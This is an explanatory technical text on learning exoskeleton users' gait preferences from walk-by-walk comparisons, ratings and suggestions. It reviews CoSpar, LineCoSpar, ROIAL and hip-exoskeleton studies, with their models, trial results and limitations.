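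People may also misjudge what they cannot see or feel. The standard versions of Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks penalise large torques (twisting forces at the joints), which a person watching a video cannot see directly. If two clips look alike but the robot strains its motors in one, the person's choice between them gives no information about the strain. The problem is worse when the hidden fault makes a behaviour look better. A wearer with little feeling in their legs might prefer a smooth gait that chafes their skin, and a person comparing two computer programs might choose the tidier one without noticing that it gives wrong results.

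More answers of the same kind would only make the learner more confident in the wrong preference. The remedy is to measure the hidden quantity, with a pressure sensor or by testing the program, and then either show the person the result or set a limit that no preference can override.

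## Tuning an exoskeleton's gait from its user's feedback

Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took 900 comparisons of short clips. With an exoskeleton, every comparison requires the user to walk, so a practical method has to work with a few dozen. Tucker and colleagues designed such a method, CoSpar, for the Atalante exoskeleton. It chooses among gaits that engineers have computed in advance. The user walks in a gait and compares it with the previous one, and the program updates its estimate of what the user likes and uses it to choose the next gait.

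### Building the library

Engineers take a long time to find a stable gait because they have to tune the constraints of an optimisation problem and then wait for a program to solve it. Nobody could stand in the exoskeleton while that happened, so engineers compute gaits beforehand over a grid of parameters such as step length. They store these in a gait library, from which an operator can start any of them immediately.

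The library for CoSpar's first experiment had 15 gaits, with step lengths spaced evenly from 0.08 to 0.18 metres, about 7 millimetres apart. Tucker and colleagues based the spacing on how well users could distinguish nearby values, since a finer grid would ask users to compare gaits that felt the same.

A gait that is stable in the optimisation problem may still fail on the machine. Tucker (2023), in *Enabling Robust and User-Customized Bipedal Locomotion on Lower-Body Assistive Devices*, ran three computed gaits on an empty Atalante, and only one kept it walking. The objective for that gait penalised motor torque and the growth of small errors when a foot lands early or late. Engineers therefore need to test the library on the hardware before anyone gets in.

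### Asking about each walk

In the human trials of CoSpar, users answered one question after each walk: did they like it more or less than the last one? They could also say they had no preference, and they decided when to end each walk.

If the user compares each walk with the previous one, twenty walks give up to 19 comparisons, but only 10 if the program presents gaits in separate pairs. Comparing each walk with several earlier ones would give more, but users had trouble remembering more than two walks at once.

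The user could also suggest a step that was longer or shorter (by 2 centimetres) or slightly longer or shorter (by 1 centimetre). CoSpar records each suggestion as a preference for the altered gait over the one just walked, and the designer can give suggestions less weight than comparisons.

### Updating the model

CoSpar assumes that each gait x has a utility f(x), which is the reward the user gets from walking in it. It starts from a Gaussian process, a prior under which the utilities of any set of gaits have a joint normal distribution. The covariance between two gaits depends on how similar they are. For step length, it is

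K(x,x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)),

where s² is the prior variance of each utility and ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. The experiment used an s² of 0.005 and an ℓ of 0.03 metres. The utilities of neighbouring gaits then have a correlation of 0.97. The correlation is 0.61 for gaits 3 centimetres apart and almost zero for the shortest and longest steps. An answer about one step length is therefore also evidence about similar ones, which is how the program can learn about 15 gaits from so few walks. The prior does not assume that longer steps are always better or always worse, as a linear reward would.

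The likelihood of an answer is the probit model, where σ is the standard deviation of the error in the user's impression of each gait:

P(i over j) = F((f(i) − f(j))/(√2 σ)).

The experiment used a σ of 0.02. A gait that is better by one prior standard deviation, about 0.07, should then win 99 per cent of comparisons, and one that is better by 0.02 should win 76 per cent.

Suppose the user's first answer is that they prefer a step of 13 centimetres to one of 10. With these settings, the average utilities given that answer are as follows, measured in prior standard deviations:

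| Step length | Average utility after one answer |
|---|---|
| 8 cm | −0.45 |
| 10 cm | −0.32 |
| 13 cm | +0.32 |
| 14.5 cm | +0.46 |
| 16 cm | +0.39 |
| 18 cm | +0.18 |

The best guess is now a step between 14 and 15 centimetres long, which the user has never tried. Under the smooth prior, the answer is evidence of a trend that continues a little way and then fades. If the user tries that length and dislikes it, the best guess will move back.

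After several answers, the exact posterior has no simple formula, so CoSpar approximates it with a normal distribution centred on the most probable utilities. This standard technique is called the Laplace approximation.

### Picking the next gait

The program could always choose the gait with the highest average utility, but it might then settle too early on a gait that is merely good. CoSpar uses posterior sampling to avoid this:

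1. Draw one complete set of utilities at random from the posterior.
2. Find the gait with the highest utility in that draw.
3. Have the user walk in it and compare it with the last gait.
4. Add the answer and any suggestion to the record, update the posterior and return to step 1.

Early on, the draws differ widely, and even a gait with a low average sometimes ranks first. As the answers accumulate, the draws become more alike and the program mostly offers gaits near the user's favourite. It learns little about the gaits the user dislikes, but the user spends less time walking in them.

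Tucker and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated preference functions, each over a grid of 900 gaits with two parameters, and ran 150 trials per run. Learning was slowest when the program presented separate pairs, which gave the fewest comparisons. Suggestions helped under every arrangement they tried. However, the simulated suggestions always pointed in the direction in which utility rose fastest, and a real user's suggestions may not.

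### Stopping and checking the result

Three able-bodied people each completed 20 walks with the 15-gait library. After only five walks, the model had narrowed down the preferred step lengths. Its final estimates were similar for the three people but not identical.

To check the estimates, Tucker and colleagues had each person walk in three more gaits: the ones the model rated best, average and worst. The gaits came in random order, and the person ranked them without knowing the model's ratings. All three people's rankings matched the model's, which would happen by chance only once in 216 tries. Energy use did not predict which gait anyone preferred.

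One of the three people then repeated the procedure with two parameters at a time, first step length and duration, then step length and width. The blind rankings again agreed with the model. These checks are good evidence that the model could separate gaits the person liked from gaits they disliked. They are weaker evidence that it had found the person's favourite, because the best and worst gaits in a library should be fairly easy to tell apart. A harder test would compare the estimated favourite with the gaits most similar to it.

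The 20-walk limit was fixed in advance. A program could instead stop when its posterior draws keep leading to the same few gaits, or when another answer is unlikely to be worth another walk. Either rule would save a user with clear preferences some effort, but a σ that is too small would make the program stop too soon.

### Searching six parameters at once

With ten values for each of six parameters, a library would have a million gaits. CoSpar tracks the covariance between every pair of gaits, so it would need a table with a trillion entries. In practice, it became inconveniently slow with four parameters and unusable with five.

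Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, avoided this problem with LineCoSpar, which searches along one line at a time. In each round, the program draws a line in a random direction through the gait with the highest estimated utility so far. Moving along the line might, for example, lengthen the step while slowing it down and tilting the pelvis. The program then updates the model only for evenly spaced points on that line and for gaits that the user has already tried or suggested. It chooses the next gait from this list by posterior sampling. With ten points on the line, the list would contain at most 68 gaits by the thirtieth walk, regardless of the number of parameters.

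A random line will rarely pass through the best gait of all, but each new line starts from the best gait found so far, so the search can keep improving. The search works especially well when a few combinations of parameters account for most of the user's preferences, for example if people who like short steps also like quick ones.

LineCoSpar also uses the logistic model instead of the probit, because it performed better in tests.

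Six able-bodied volunteers who had never used an exoskeleton tried the method, which tuned step length, duration, width and height, and the pelvis's sideways and forward tilt. The researchers chose these parameters partly because users could understand them well enough to suggest changes. Each session lasted about two hours, half of it spent on preparation, and included 30 walks. Without telling the volunteers, the researchers then began a check in which each person compared the gait the model predicted they would like best with four random gaits.

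Four people preferred the model's predicted best gait all four times, one did so three times, and one only once. In total, they preferred it in 20 of 24 comparisons, where chance would give 12. The average is encouraging, but the procedure seems to have failed for one of the six people, and nobody would have known without the check. A clinic could use such a check to decide whether a user needs more trials.

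The users' favourite step lengths ranged from 8.4 to 17.7 centimetres, nearly the full range in the library. The researchers also looked for a formula that would predict everyone's preferences from the movement of the body's weight and the pressure under the feet. They fitted it to five people at a time and tested it on the sixth. It predicted 62.5 to 100 per cent of the preferences for five of the users, but only 12.5 per cent for the other, who liked gaits that kept the pressure close beneath the body's centre of mass. They concluded that probably no single measure captures what every user wants, which is a good reason to keep asking users individually.

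### Mapping preferences and avoiding bad gaits

CoSpar and LineCoSpar look for a favourite and learn little about the rest of the library. Someone designing a new library would also want to know which gaits people dislike and which parameters matter most. Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, developed a method for this purpose. It asks for a rating after each walk as well as an optional comparison with the previous one. The ratings are ordinal labels with definitions that the users hear in advance:

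- Very bad: the user feels so unsafe or uncomfortable that they never want to repeat the gait.
- Bad: the user dislikes the gait but does not feel unsafe or uncomfortable.
- Neutral: the user neither likes nor dislikes it and would try it again.
- Good: the user likes it and would be willing to walk in it for a long time.

A choice among four labels can provide up to two bits of information, twice as much as a comparison. But Li and colleagues expected the labels to be noisier, because users must remember all their earlier walks to rate consistently.

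ROIAL chooses the gait whose label and comparison should together be most informative. This could lead it to offer unpleasant gaits again and again, so it considers only those that satisfy

estimated utility + λ × uncertainty > cut-off between very bad and bad.

Suppose the cut-off is −1, λ is 0.45, and a gait has an estimated utility of −1.2 with an uncertainty of 0.6. The left side is then −0.93, so the program may still offer the gait. If further answers reduce the uncertainty to 0.2 without changing the estimate, the left side falls to −1.11 and the program avoids the gait. A positive λ lets the program try unfamiliar gaits that might be acceptable, while a negative λ excludes them until there is evidence in their favour.

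The paper gives λ as 0.45 for the human trials. In its simulations, setting λ to −0.45 led to fewer very bad gaits, and the program predicted users' answers about as well within the acceptable region, so this more cautious setting looks preferable for patients. Neither setting guarantees safety, because the program learns which gaits are very bad partly by having the user try some. Li and colleagues regard an occasional bad gait as tolerable, which is reasonable if the gait is uncomfortable but not if it could injure someone. Engineers have to remove dangerous gaits from the library beforehand.

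The experiment used a library of 1,750 gaits, which combined ten step lengths, seven step durations and five values for each of two pelvis tilts. To save computing time, the program considered a random 500 gaits in each round. Three people without disabilities each took 30 walks to train the model and another 10 to test it, without knowing when the test began. The test excluded any gait that the model predicted would be very bad.

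Most of the predicted labels were within one category of the user's own label. This is a lenient standard, because a model that always predicted "neutral" would meet it whenever the user answered "bad", "neutral" or "good". The training walks covered less than 2 per cent of the library, so Li and colleagues expect more walks to improve the predictions.

The maps showed that all three people strongly disliked the smallest pelvis tilts, so a designer could reasonably leave those gaits out of the next library, or at least offer them last. They disagreed about step length and duration. The two experienced users seemed to care most about step duration and sideways tilt, while the newcomer seemed to care most about forward tilt. With only three people, this could be due to experience or to other differences between them.

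### Two people with paraplegia

None of these volunteers depended on the machine to walk. Tucker's thesis describes a test with two people who did, both with complete motor paraplegia. The gaits varied in step length, steps per minute and how far the centre of mass was offset.

The test combined the two kinds of learning. ROIAL first mapped each person's preferences in two-hour sessions, and LineCoSpar then searched for the favourite gait in further two-hour sessions. The first maps suggested that comfort depended on the parameters in similar ways for both people. After the second stage, however, their estimated favourites differed:

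| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Step length | 0.11 m | 0.13 m |
| Steps per minute | 74 | 80 |
| Centre-of-mass offset | 0.5 cm | 0 cm |

The thesis gives the step lengths as 0.11 and 0.13 centimetres, which must be a mistake. At 74 steps a minute, someone taking steps of 0.11 centimetres would travel about 8 centimetres a minute. If the unit is metres, the values fall within the range of the earlier libraries and give speeds of about 0.14 and 0.17 metres per second.

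The test shows that people who cannot demonstrate a gait can take part in the whole procedure, and that the procedure produces a specific gait for each of them. This matters because the earlier results might not have carried over. An able-bodied user can feel their legs moving and compare the movement with their usual walk. Someone with a spinal cord injury may have little feeling in their legs, and may judge a gait mainly by how it moves their trunk and how secure they feel.

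Two people are too few to show how often the procedure works. If it suited only half of all users, it would still suit both members of a randomly chosen pair a quarter of the time. The difference between the two users' favourite gaits could reflect taste, body size, the order of the gaits or noise in the answers, and distinguishing these explanations would take repeated sessions. A good rating for the final gait would not show that the tuning helped, because many other gaits in the library might earn the same rating. Showing that the tuning is worth the hours it takes would require each user to compare the result blind with a gait chosen by a therapist, or with the machine's standard gait.

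### Devices that assist part of the stride

Researchers have used similar methods with exoskeletons that add force to the wearer's own steps. The wearer controls the gait, and the program tunes the timing and strength of the assistance. The designers set limits on a torque curve instead of using a library of whole gaits. The curve specifies how hard the motors push at each point in the stride.

Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri tuned six features of this curve for a hip exoskeleton in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025). Eight healthy people walked on a treadmill and made 12 comparisons each. For each comparison, they walked for 20 seconds with one curve, 5 without assistance and 20 with another, so each person needed only eight minutes of assisted walking. The short walks also made the two options easier to remember.

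The program chose from 40 randomly generated curves and modeled the reward as a weighted sum of the features. Such a reward is always highest when each feature is at one end of its range, so the model cannot represent a user who prefers a moderate push, whereas the Gaussian process in CoSpar can.

In the check, each person compared their preferred curve with altered versions. Most people consistently chose the original, but four of the eight failed when the altered curve changed how quickly the push built up. Ramella and colleagues suggest that people are less sensitive to this feature once the timing and size of the peak are right. Twelve comparisons may also have been too few to learn people's preferences for it. Either way, the estimated values for this feature should not be taken as reliable preferences.

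Wearers generally chose curves that pushed in time with their movements and rejected curves that opposed those movements more. This is some evidence that their answers reflected real differences in how the device interacted with them. Ramella and colleagues tested only one walking speed and did not measure energy use.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, did both. Their hip exoskeleton also has six parameters, the time and torque of three points on the curve. The model is a Gaussian process with a probit likelihood, as in CoSpar, but the program chooses two new settings for each question. It scores every candidate by its estimated utility plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is larger when it chooses one of the two settings than when it chooses the other, and both bonuses shrink as answers accumulate.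 Most candidates are near settings that have done well, and the rest are random so that the search does not get stuck.

Five able-bodied people who already knew the device tuned it at three walking speeds, with 20 comparisons in each run. They then preferred the tuned curve to a random one 90.7 per cent of the time. They were less likely to choose the tuned curve when the random one was similar, so the success rate depends partly on how different the random curves are.

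Assistance tuned to users' preferences also reduced their energy use, by 14.5 to 15.4 per cent compared with wearing the device switched off and by 8.6 to 13.0 per cent compared with not wearing it. The second comparison is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use an exoskeleton. Only two or three people took part in these measurements. Averaged over two people, muscle activity was about 20 per cent higher with random assistance curves than with the tuned ones.

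These are the five tests with people who could walk unaided:

| Study | People | Parameters | Walks judged before the check | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSpar, main test | 3 | 1 | 20 | All three blind rankings matched |
| LineCoSpar | 6 | 6 | 30 | 20 of 24 choices favoured the tuned gait over a random one |
| ROIAL | 3 | 4 | 30 | Most labels right to within one category |
| Ramella and colleagues | 8 | 6 | 24 | Four people failed when the rise time changed |
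| Liu and colleagues | 5 | 6 | 40 at each speed, per run | 90.7 per cent chose the tuned curve over a random one |

The percentages do not show which method is best, because the devices, the parameters and the difficulty of the checks differed. Liu and colleagues emphasise that their method needs few interactions and contrast it with earlier preference-based methods that tuned at most four parameters. But LineCoSpar had already tuned six, and its 30 walks are fewer than the 40 needed to compare 20 separate pairs.

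Liu and colleagues also summarise two other approaches. In 2023, Lee and colleagues tuned four parameters of an ankle exoskeleton in 50 rounds, starting from a model they had trained on other people's preferences. Such a model can give the search a better starting point, but it requires collecting data beforehand and may be wrong about an unusual user. In 2025, Arens and colleagues tuned two parameters of a soft back exosuit, a garment that assists with lifting and lowering, in 12 rounds. They needed no data from other people, but used existing knowledge of the smallest differences in assistance that wearers can notice to avoid asking about settings that feel the same.

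### Fatigue and changing preferences

All these models assume that a gait's utility stays constant during a session. If the user gets tired, each walk may feel slightly worse than the last. Suppose two gaits are equally good, but fatigue lowers the user's impression of the second by 0.01. With CoSpar's σ of 0.02, the user will prefer the second only 36 per cent of the time. The program offers the gaits it considers best more often as the session goes on, so fatigue penalizes the gaits that should win the most. Getting used to the machine has the opposite effect, because later gaits benefit from practice.

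Liu and colleagues gave people a five-minute break after every 15 minutes of walking and kept the experiments under two hours a day. Breaks reduce fatigue but not the effect of practice. The operator could check for both effects by having the user repeat an early gait near the end and rate it again.

Preferences can also change over weeks as users gain confidence. The LineCoSpar paper lists this as a problem for future research, and the differences between newcomers and experienced users in the ROIAL trials are consistent with it. Such changes are more likely to affect tuning over several sessions, as in the paraplegia test, than tuning in one afternoon. If the program gives old and new answers equal weight, it may settle on a gait somewhere between the one the user wanted as a beginner and the one they want now.

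CoSpar's model allows a different σ for each answer, so a simple remedy would be for the operator to raise σ for older answers. Suppose the user once preferred a gait whose estimated utility is now 0.03 higher than the alternative's. Raising σ from 0.02 to 0.06 lowers the model's probability for that answer from 86 to 64 per cent, so the answer has much less influence on the estimates. If σ rises too steeply with an answer's age, however, the user will have to answer the same questions again at every visit.

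### Comfort, health and what the library leaves out

The gait a person finds most comfortable may not be the best for their health. A short, slow step might feel secure but provide less of the exercise a therapist wants. None of these trials measured long-term health effects.

Liu and colleagues suggest feeding both patients' answers and clinicians' evaluations into the optimisation as preferences. But if the program pools them as though they came from one person, it will weight them in a way nobody has chosen. A patient who gave twenty answers would have more influence than a clinician who gave five, simply because the patient answered more questions. It seems better to keep the roles separate. The clinician can exclude gaits that are unsafe or defeat the purpose of the treatment, and the patient can choose freely among the rest. When the clinician's concern is a matter of degree, such as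 a little more exercise for a little less comfort, the two can discuss a few gaits from the patient's map.

If the library lacks the movement a patient wants, the program will still return a favourite, and that favourite may beat random alternatives in the check. A favourite at the edge of the range is one warning sign. In the LineCoSpar trials, one person's best step height was the lowest available, and in Ramella and colleagues' study, all eight people preferred the extension push to peak near the earliest time allowed. The obvious response is to extend the range, if that is safe, and ask again.

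Engineers can also use people's answers to shape the gaits while computing them. Tucker did this with a two-legged robot that carries no passenger. After each pair of gaits, a person said which was better, and the program used the answer to adjust the constraints of the optimisation problem and compute new gaits. In 50 rounds, the robot went from failed gaits to robust walking on compliant legs. A person in the machine would have fallen when those early gaits failed, so engineers would have to test every new gait on an empty exoskeleton first, and the user would have to come back another day to try it.
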